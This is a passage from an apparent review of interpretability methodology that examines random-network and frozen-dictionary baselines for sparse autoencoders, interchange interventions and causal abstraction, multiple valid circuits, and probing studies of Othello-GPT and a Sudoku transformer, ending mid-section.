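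The results with tighter constraints fit this explanation. The causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681 as the required cosine with r rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, and to 0.562 when uniformly random directions were fixed. In these four settings, a direction can reach a cosine of at most about 0.6, 0.44, 0.31 and 0 with a feature at right angles to r. The soft-frozen result therefore shows that approximate directions are enough for a good editing score, not that random ones are.

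Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because, after 5% of training, most decoder directions had hardly moved but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They suggest that SAEs may do well by making small adjustments to random directions. But the directions can keep changing after reconstruction levels off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while a measure of the decoder directions' reproducibility kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

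All of the baselines use the trained language model. Gemma has learned to represent Paris, Tokyo and the tone of reviews, and a partly random SAE still receives its activations. One baseline also draws its frozen decoder directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. A tie between a trained and a frozen SAE is therefore evidence that the score can't be used to validate what the SAE learned, but not that the model lacks structure.

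Training SAEs on random transformers tests the opposite case, a trained tool on an untrained model. Combining the two nulls would give four conditions, pairing a trained or random model with a trained or frozen SAE. If a frozen SAE scored 0.69 on sparse probing with trained Gemma but 0.55 with random Gemma, most of its success would come from the model's training.

The preprint abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML version's abstract concludes more narrowly that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and the frozen baselines support only this narrower conclusion.

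### When the true features are known

The broader claim rests mainly on a test with artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated data by combining 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on it. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well even when most of its directions are wrong.

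This figure counts every feature equally, however rarely it occurs. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones, so the SAEs recovered a larger share of the features' occurrences. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while Matryoshka, one of the other designs, recovered 0.03%. The failure depends on the type of SAE and the data.

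The features in this test occurred independently, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated it on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 100 latents active, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.825 for TopK and between 0.375 and 0.499 for the other SAEs. With the benchmark's recommended 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, random directions would give about 0.13, so even the weaker SAEs had learned something about the features.

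Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artefact of artificial data, because frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive on real activations. This argument is circular, since they had just shown that the scores used on real activations don't indicate whether an SAE has recovered the features. A tie on those scores therefore can't show that TopK failed to recover them.

### Tests that separate learned dictionaries from random ones

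Other work from 2026 shows which measurements are sensitive to an SAE's training. Chanin estimated the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores that can be detected from a single run of each. For one widely used SAE on Gemma-2-2B, this was 0.035 for one-latent probing and 0.016 for interpretability. By this rough guide, single runs can detect the interpretability gap of 0.03 but not the headline probing gap of the same size. Sparse probing scores can also hit a ceiling. On artificial data, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, although they differed considerably in how well they recovered the true features.

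Removing latents gives a more direct comparison. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated single latents in Gemma-2-2B and measured how much its next-word predictions changed relative to the size of the change in activations. Latents from a trained SAE had 2.1 times the effect of those from an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of those from a soft-frozen one. Noël attributes most of the advantage to the encoder.

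In a more closely matched comparison, the trained SAE's advantage over a soft-frozen one was 1.11 times (95% interval 0.98 to 1.27) with a required cosine of 0.8, and 1.36 times (1.24 to 1.58) with 0.9. Whether the trained SAE clearly beats the baseline therefore depends on how tightly the baseline is frozen. By the end of training, the freely trained decoder's directions had a median cosine of only 0.23 with their starting values, further evidence that SAEs don't stay close to their random start.

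These ablation results also depend on the token at which the researcher ablates the latent. Researchers usually choose the token where the latent is most active, but across six SAEs that Noël trained from the same initial weights, that token was the same for only 13.9% of latents, averaged over pairs of SAEs. Testing at different tokens can therefore account for part of a difference between a trained and a frozen SAE.

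Another approach is to check whether separately trained SAEs find the same latents. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs from different random starts on two image networks and matched their latents by direction. Li then tested whether removing a latent changed the network's output in nearly the same way as removing its match. The effects matched this closely for 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs in three settings. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, they did so for none of 3,200 pairs in any setting.

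But the frozen SAEs had almost no chance of passing. If two latents' directions have a cosine of c, the mismatch between their contributions at the edited layer is at least 1 − c² on Li's scale. Meeting the limit of 0.25 requires a cosine of 0.87, but the best match among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.14. (Li applies the limit to the network's final output, but the mismatch at the edited layer predicted nearly every result.) The agreement between trained SAEs is better evidence, because they started from unrelated random directions and still learned latents with the same effect.

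Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds can also distinguish trained from random models when description scores can't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents from a random GPT-2 could get high description scores even though they didn't recur across seeds.

Learned latents can outperform random directions individually without clearly outperforming them in combination. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to predictions about clinical trials, chose the best single feature for each of many trial attributes using half the trials and scored it on the other half. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.40 for SAE features and 0.22 for random directions. But a probe that combined many SAE features predicted whether a trial would be completed 1.8 percentage points better than one that combined random directions, and the interval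 for this difference included zero. Random directions can together preserve most of the information even if none of them corresponds to an attribute.

Editing only a few latents may expose the same weakness. Shi and colleagues report that frozen random dictionaries score close to trained ones on several metrics but do worse when a few edits must produce a specified change in behaviour.

### Several nulls on one model

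Each null removes a different possible source of a score, so using several on the same model can help show where the score comes from. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) did this in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* with Toto, a transformer that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as response times and disk usage. They fitted linear probes to Toto's activations to predict four properties of each series: how often the system records a value (cadence), the type of measurement, the part of the system it describes (domain), and the number of variables.

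They compared these probes with a probe given shuffled labels, probes on Toto with random weights, and probes on Toto with its 12 trained blocks in the wrong order. They also used two kinds of baseline without Toto. One was a linear probe on six simple statistics of the latest input, such as its mean and spread. The other was four models trained directly on the input. The table shows the best of these four for each property. The scores are macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, averaged over five splits of the data.

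| Property | Trained Toto | Shuffled labels | Random weights | Blocks reordered | Six statistics | Best model on raw input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.486 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.409 | 0.633 |
| Measurement type | 0.545 | 0.321 | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.347 | 0.498 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.317 | 0.362 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.482 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.217 | 0.250 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.961 |

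All four properties pass the random-network baseline, and the number of variables exceeds it by the most, 0.221. But six simple statistics predict the number of variables better than Toto's activations do, and a model trained on the raw input predicts it almost perfectly. With only the random-network comparison, it would be as strong a finding as cadence. Training seems to have helped Toto keep some of this information in a readable form, but much less than the input contains. Some of the raw-input models had direct access to the number of variables, though one without it still scored 0.663.

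A linear probe also predicts domain clearly better from Toto than from the random network, by 0.122, but an ordinary classifier trained on the raw input does equally well. Toto's training therefore made domain easier for a linear probe to read, but no easier to predict than it already was from the input.

Cadence is the clearest case of learned structure. Random weights raise the score only 0.061 above the shuffled-label result, so the probe's flexibility and the untrained architecture explain little of Toto's 0.766. Putting the trained blocks in the wrong order removes most of the gain, though every weight keeps its trained value. The score therefore depends on how the blocks work together, which a comparison with random weights could not have shown. Toto also scored higher than all four raw-input models in all five splits of the data, for cadence and, by a smaller margin, measurement type.

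The raw-input models might catch up if given more examples, since they learned from only 500 series, whereas Toto had already trained on a large collection of similar data. It is also unknown whether Toto's training data included some of the test series. If it did, the trained network would have an advantage that none of the nulls could detect.

Mavani and colleagues also tested whether Toto uses the information a probe can read from its activations. They fitted a probe to predict how sharply a series would spike next, then mixed activations from a series with large spikes into those for a calm one. This moved the probe's prediction in the intended direction more often than mixing in activations from a randomly chosen series did. But Toto's forecasts didn't shift to match, and on average the spiky series produced the spikier forecast less than half the time. They didn't run this test for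 cadence, so it's still unknown whether Toto uses cadence to forecast.

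## Circuits and algorithms found in random networks

As the test on Toto's forecasts illustrated, a probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Many researchers therefore test explanations with interventions, changing part of a network's activity and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the method is flexible enough, even a random network that can't do the task can get a perfect score on such a test.

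### Circuits and interchange interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that leads from input to output. To test one, researchers remove everything else and compare the circuit's outputs with the full network's. The circuit is perfectly faithful if the outputs agree for every input. They then try to work out what each part computes.

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple algorithm accurately summarises a complicated system. Roughly, changing a step of the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the system. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input (the source) and record some of its activations, then run it on another input (the base) with the recorded values swapped in. The intervention succeeds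 if the algorithm gives the same output as the network after the corresponding swap. The share of interventions that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

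h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we think h₁ stores x₁. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying x₁ from the source should change the answer to "true". But h₁ is 0.60 for the source and h₂ is 0.94 for the base. They add up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis fails.

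The swap fails because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20°, which mixes them. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and undo our rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer changes as predicted. In larger networks, Geiger and colleagues train the rotation while keeping the network frozen. This rotation is an alignment map, which specifies where in the activations to find each of the algorithm's variables.

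They tried the method on a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects, each object a list of random numbers, and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first layer of a trained network, a rotation gave an IIA of 1.00 for an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The best alignment with individual neurons reached only 0.73.

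Geiger and colleagues also ran the method on random networks, which perform at chance on this task. In small networks, no rotation raised the IIA. The IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search. They present the experiment as a check that their method "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This description is fair for the small networks but less so for the wide ones.

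### How an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction allows any invertible map, not just rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map isn't restricted further and five assumptions hold, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with four possible inputs. Suppose the map turns the activations for input 1 into the pair (1, 1), those for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate then identifies the input, so the first coordinate alone determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. If the base is input 1 and the source is input 3, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (3, 1), a pair that none of the four inputs maps to. We can therefore choose which activations (3, 1) maps back to, and we choose some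 that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Doing the same for the other 11 mismatched pairs gives an IIA of 1. The map is now a lookup table, and we could build one for any algorithm, so we learn nothing from it about how the network computes.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
| --- | --- |
| The inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do | Leaves unused activations for the mismatched pairs |
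| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Lets a coordinate identify the input |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | Guarantees a suitable choice for every pair |
| The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, with a spare unit in each layer | Gives every variable a place and keeps the rest of the information |
| The network solves the task | Makes the answer correct when there is no swap |

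Random transformers easily meet the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds for them with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

Random networks normally fail the fifth condition, which requires the network to do the task. Without a swap, the map can't correct a wrong answer, because mapping the activations to coordinates and straight back returns the original activations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a random network that can't do the task. But Sutter and colleagues calculate IIA on inputs with swaps, where the map can change the answer. A random network could therefore still score highly, and they ran experiments to see whether training could find a map that makes it do so.

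### High scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as their non-linear maps and trained them on a million or more swaps. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 0.80 on hierarchical equality in a random network with 16 units per layer, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

The result was stronger for language models from the Pythia family on a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops after "Kristi gave something to", so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map on the middle layer, the IIA was perfect for random models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their IIA was lower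 after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that after training, these models' activations are concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including step 0. The trained map had supplied an ability that the frozen network lacked, as trained embeddings did for the random transformers that could add.

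The sentences used to test the map were new, but they reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could find no alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. On the random model, the map had probably learned to push the output towards particular names, which doesn't help with names that weren't in the training sentences.

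This fits their own caveat that the theorem guarantees a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it or that it will work on new data. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. One of their algorithms for hierarchical equality stores the whole first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step. On a trained network, no kind of map scored much above 0.50 for this algorithm. The non-linear map scored above 0.99 on its training data when it had only 1,000 swaps to learn, but no higher than 0.55 when it had 1.28 million.

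Testing on new data doesn't always reveal that a map is doing the computation itself, though. In the hierarchical equality test, the map scored over 0.80 on the random network, even though the objects were fresh lists of random numbers that it could not have memorised. It had probably learned to do part of the comparison.

### Linear and non-linear maps

The two kinds of map give quite different pictures of the same networks.

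| Network and task | Linear map | Non-linear map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, hierarchical equality | High in the first layer, much lower in the third | Near-perfect in all three layers |
| Random, hierarchical equality | Lower, but rises during training | Over 0.80 |
| Random Pythia-410M, names | Well below perfect | Near-perfect |
| Trained Pythia-410M, names | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
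| Random Pythia-410M, unfamiliar names | No alignment | No alignment |
| Trained Pythia-410M, unfamiliar names | Reasonably high | Perfect |

Linear maps follow what the network has learned more closely, but this favors them only if they also identify the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues tested this on two networks that they had trained to compute the same function with different, known algorithms. The function was "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each record whether a pair of objects matches. Because this always equals "Q and (P or R)", they could train one network to compute the values of "P and Q" and "Q and R" first, and the other to compute the values of Q and "P or R" first.

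With a linear map, the method the network was using had a perfect IIA, while the other method had about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With a non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared, so the test no longer showed which method the network was using.

This is good evidence against unrestricted maps but weaker evidence that linear maps are enough, because the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map can easily find it. If a network used one of these methods but stored its variables in a non-linear form, a linear map could miss them.

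Linear maps occasionally gave an IIA higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may also have learned the task. Researchers could report this comparison routinely, since it needs no extra experiments.

### Every explanation of a small network

Restricting the map reduces the number of explanations that fit, but more than one may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations that fit in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

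They searched both from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. In the first search, they ran every possible sub-network by itself and kept those that gave the right answer for every input. For each of these, they listed every way of describing its units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that was consistent with the activations. In the second search, they looked for groups of units that matched an algorithm's variables with an IIA of 1.

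The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 descriptions each and 45,543 in total. A search in the other direction started from two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit description. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

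These counts overstate how many truly different explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 descriptions of one circuit, but these use only six ways of dividing the units' activations into 0 and 1, each with four sets of names for the gates. For example, one first-layer unit, P, is 0 only when both inputs are true, and another, Q, is 1 only when both are false. P can't be 0 while Q is 1, so "P or Q" always equals P. Yet calling a later unit "P or Q" counts as a different description from calling it "P".

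The six ways of dividing the activations also have a simple cause. A unit can have three levels of activity, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are true. A logic gate has only two values, so each description has to merge two of the levels, and different descriptions merge different ones. If descriptions allowed three values, a single description could cover several of the existing ones. Some of the perfect circuits may also be smaller circuits with a harmless connection added. Even so, more than one explanation would remain, because the same algorithm also fitted different sets of units.

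Méloux and colleagues briefly report that random networks that happen to compute a logic gate also have several explanations, but they give no counts. Unlike the random Pythia models, these networks perform the task, so a circuit found in one isn't a false positive. The result shows that a network can have several explanations without any training.

### Two pathways to one answer

An even smaller network shows why several circuits can fit, and what separates them. Let X be 1 if a sentence repeats a name and 0 otherwise. Two units copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

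A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

To test a circuit, we set every unit outside it to 0. If we keep only A, then Y = A = X. If we keep only B, then Y = B = X. Keeping both also gives Y = X, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful.

Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units but leaves a tie between A and B. These explanations are incompatible because a different unit carries the information in each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a preference for simplicity can't break the tie when the model is symmetric and the two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other.

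Forcing one unit to a value that it would not normally have does separate the circuits:

| Intervention | Actual output | Predicted by A alone | Predicted by B alone | Predicted by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 1, force A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, force B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts all four outputs, so choosing the smallest circuit would have eliminated the best explanation. An interchange intervention also detects the problem. Suppose the algorithm copies X into a variable and outputs that variable, which we align with A alone. The algorithm then predicts the right output for three of the four combinations of base and source. It fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because B keeps the output at 1. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)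 is 0.75, but it rises to 1 if we align the variable with A and B together.

The first two rows of the table also show that removing either unit alone changes nothing. A researcher who only removed units one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Other parts of a language model can similarly compensate for a removed part, which researchers call the hydra effect.

Now suppose the network learned this task from examples, and we compare it with 100 random networks. We score circuits by how often they correctly report a repeated name in 1,000 new sentences, and the best circuit in any random network gets 60% right. Circuit A gets 100%, so it beats every random network and p = 1/101. But circuit B and the circuit with both units also get 100%, so they have the same p-value. Adding more random networks would lower all three p-values equally. The comparison shows that an untrained network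 doesn't produce such a score, but it gives no reason to prefer one of these circuits in the trained network over the others.

If we measured faithfulness instead, random networks might score as well as the trained one. A random network that gives the same answer to every sentence can have many perfectly faithful circuits, because a circuit only has to give that one answer.

### Narrowing the explanations down

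Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly. This rules out lookup tables, but even a perfect score can be consistent with two interpretations. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, such as "taxi" and "car". Using a rotation, they found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then used a second rotation to split the same part of the activations into one piece for each word, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT may therefore have been storing the two words rather than the relation between them. In the hierarchical equality network, they made a similar attempt to find the identity of the first object inside the variable for a matching pair, but the IIA was only about 0.50. This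 is evidence that the network computed whether the objects matched rather than just storing them.

If nobody knows how the network stores its features, researchers can report the IIA for maps of several sizes. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, only the more complex maps scored near-perfectly at step 0. Later in training, maps with one or two layers did too, and by the end a linear map came close. The trained model therefore needed a smaller map for a high score than the random one did, although their best scores were similar. Description length similarly takes a probe's complexity into account. But reporting IIA by map size doesn't establish how to weigh accuracy against complexity, so it is unclear whether a linear map that scores 0.90 supports an algorithm better than a two-layer map that scores 0.99.

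Another option is to use statistical tests, as Shi and colleagues did in 2024 when they added hypothesis tests to the usual criteria for circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes their work as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. Such a test could, for example, compare a circuit with randomly chosen circuits of the same size in the same network. This would guard against circuits that do well by luck, but A and B would both pass in the network with two pathways.

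*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends reporting every explanation that fits rather than choosing one arbitrarily. For the network with two pathways, that means reporting all three circuits if we have tested only faithfulness, and one circuit after the four interventions. Adding new kinds of intervention can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. Nobody can list every explanation that fits a large network, but researchers can at least report the different circuits they find when they repeat the search with other settings or data.

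Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a single explanation is necessary, noting that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which differ in their terms but make identical predictions. Whether such differences matter depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the three circuits is enough to predict Y from X, but stopping the network from reporting repeated names requires the circuit with both units, because the network would still report them through B if only A were removed.

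## Findings that pass the baseline and still lack support

In the network with two pathways, all three circuits beat every random network, but only one predicted what happens when we force a unit to an unusual value. Probes, SAE latents and similarity scores can also pass the baseline without supporting the claims based on them. Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, is a useful first case because two studies tested the same network in different ways.

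### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the sequence of squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rose only to 0.02%, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

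They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers.

| Probe | Random network | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Small neural network | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Always guessing "empty" would give an error of 47%. Probes on the random network do much better because its activations preserve which squares the players have used. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned disc colours at random would have an error of about 23.5%. The linear probes had about this error on both networks, so they may have learned little about colour from either.

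The difference is much larger for the non-linear probe, whose error in the seventh layer was 26.2% on the random network and 1.7% on the trained one. The random activations probably contained the colours too, since the moves determine the board, but only training the network made them readable to this probe.

That gap doesn't show that the network consults the board when it predicts a move. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported a board with one square changed. They repeatedly applied

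x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the list of activations, L is the probe's error if the altered board is the right answer, and α sets the step size. They made the edit in several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise pick up information about the original board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted the mistakes in both directions.

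In 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised which moves follow such boards, since they never occur in its training data. The probe was also trained only on board positions, not on the network's predictions, so it couldn't learn which edits produce the desired answer, as the flexible alignment maps tested on random Pythia models could. These edits are therefore much stronger evidence that the network uses the board than the gap between the probes was, although Li and colleagues reported results from the starting layer that worked best.

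### The right information with the wrong label

Because the linear probes did badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the probes did badly because of their labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75.0% with "black", "white" and "empty".

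Let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does, and let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour is then t × m, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of t and m reproduces their product, so a linear probe can't recover colour from them. A non-linear probe can multiply them, which is why it had succeeded with the less suitable colour labels. It had also beaten the random network by more than 24 points, so the baseline didn't show that a simpler description existed.

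With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations in each layer. This reduced mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10, about as much as the non-linear edits did.

Their random-network baseline was less reliable. Their linear probe on a random network scored between 34% and 37%, while always guessing "empty" would score 53%, so they may have fitted the probe poorly. Li and colleagues' linear probes on a random network had scored 71% to 73%, though with the colour labels. The trained network's 99.6% beats both baselines, but training would appear to add about 65 points over the first and 27 over the second.

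Even the better label doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the complete board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest it may use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are more likely to be legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 mistakes on average, so the network apparently uses that representation there but doesn't rely on it alone.

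The obvious label for what a network represents can also be wrong in Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. Linear probes for the digit in each cell levelled off at about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a given row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfect in the middle layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the network organises the puzzle by its constraints rather than its cells.

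The paper reports three kinds of causal test but no random-network baseline for the probes. The baseline matters because the network receives each clue as a token such as "5 in row 1, column 1". A row can contain only one 5, so whether it has one is the sum of nine yes-or-no facts about the input, and a random network could preserve that sum.

However, a rough calculation suggests that a probe of a random network would do better on cells than on rows. With 25 clues and 576 dimensions, the crude probe from the section on untrained networks has a noise of √(25/576), or 0.21, for one token and √(9 × 25/576), or 0.63, for the nine tokens that could put a 5 in a row. The trained network shows the opposite order, probably because of training. A fitted probe would do better than the crude one on both tasks, so the baseline would still be worth measuring.

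Another piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Probes for whether a digit could still go in a cell were also perfect, and the probe vectors for two cells had a cosine of about 0.33 if the cells shared a row, column or box, and 0.65 if they shared two. This fits the idea that each cell's vector is the sum of a row vector, a column vector and a box vector, which would give cosines of 1/3 and 2/3 if these component vectors were perpendicular and equally long.

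But a network that only carried the clues forward could give nearly the same numbers. Each cell has 20 others whose digits it cannot repeat. Two cells in the same row but different boxes share 7 of these 20, and two cells in the same row and box share 13. If a probe weighted the 20 clues equally, the cosines would be 0.35 and 0.65. For two cells that are in neighbouring boxes but share no row or column, the cosine would be 0 under the constraint account and 0.30 under the clue account. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.06 in the sixth layer, which supports their interpretation.

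Their causal tests also support it. They edited the row, column and box directions so that the digit the network was about to place appeared to be there already. Making this edit in the fourth layer lowered the placement's logit (the raw score the network converts into a probability) by about 25 and changed the top prediction in more than 99% of cases. The new prediction was still a legal placement 73% of the time, so the edit hadn't simply broken the network.

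The other two tests had controls for specificity. Removing an attention head that focused on three columns raised the logits of illegal placements in those columns by 1.43, but slightly lowered them in other columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each seemed to detect when a particular cell had only one possible digit left. On boards with two such cells, ablating one cell's neurons lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59. The logit for the other cell's digit rose slightly, so the ablation hadn't damaged such placements in general.

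### Information that the task does not need

A network can contain information that does not help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then used other sentences to probe the encoders for tense.

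For an encoder that averaged the states of an LSTM, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%. It was 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, where tense varied. The results were similar for the grammatical number of subjects and objects. (An automatic tool selected the sentences and agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained.)

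Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started from random values, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. An encoder with pretrained embeddings would therefore probably beat a fully random network on tense. The comparison would correctly indicate learned structure, but that structure would come from another task, and the encoder's own task would not require it.

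Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which an encoder had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. A probe predicted whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, even though the "c" was irrelevant to the task.

Any method that divides activations into features without checking what later layers do with them may find features in the activations that the network does not use in its computation. A random-network baseline detects only some of these cases.

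Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the numbers as unrelated. Its activations will still trace a version of the curve, and an SAE may find latents for different stretches of it. A random network's activations would also trace the curve, so the baseline would reveal that these latents aren't evidence that the network learned it.

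Now suppose a trained network uses ten units to approximate the square of some quantity x:

x² ≈ w₁ReLU(a₁x + b₁) + … + w₁₀ReLU(a₁₀x + b₁₀)

The next layer receives only this weighted sum. Changing the activations along nine of their ten independent directions leaves the sum, and therefore the output, unchanged. Training an SAE on these activations does not favour the tenth direction. If x is something the network had to learn, such as how favourable a film review is, a random network won't have these latents, so they would pass the baseline even though most of what they describe has no effect on later layers.

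An SAE can also divide useful information differently from the network. For example, a network might recognise red and blue squares and circles, with later layers that use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object. It could instead learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", with only one active. Training favours the second set because it is sparser, though the first set matches what the later layers use.

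One reply is to edit a feature and see whether the output changes. This would expose the nine ignored directions, but an edit can also work if its direction is only close to the one the network uses, as the soft-frozen decoders showed. Another reply is that "red square" and "red circle" are still useful to know about, and that we can combine their effects to find the effect of "red". That is enough for someone who wants to know which concepts a network represents, but it is less helpful for someone tracing the computation. They would first have to work out which latents to combine, and the purpose of using an SAE was to find a simple description.

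Methods that analyse several layers use more of the relevant information. Transcoders, for example, use sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input, but they could still find latents for the unused curve or merge colour with shape.

### Concept labels and ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how often findings that pass a first test also pass a second, independent one. The first is a descriptive test, which checks the property that made a finding look interesting. The second is a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the interpretation is right. The paper defines three rates:

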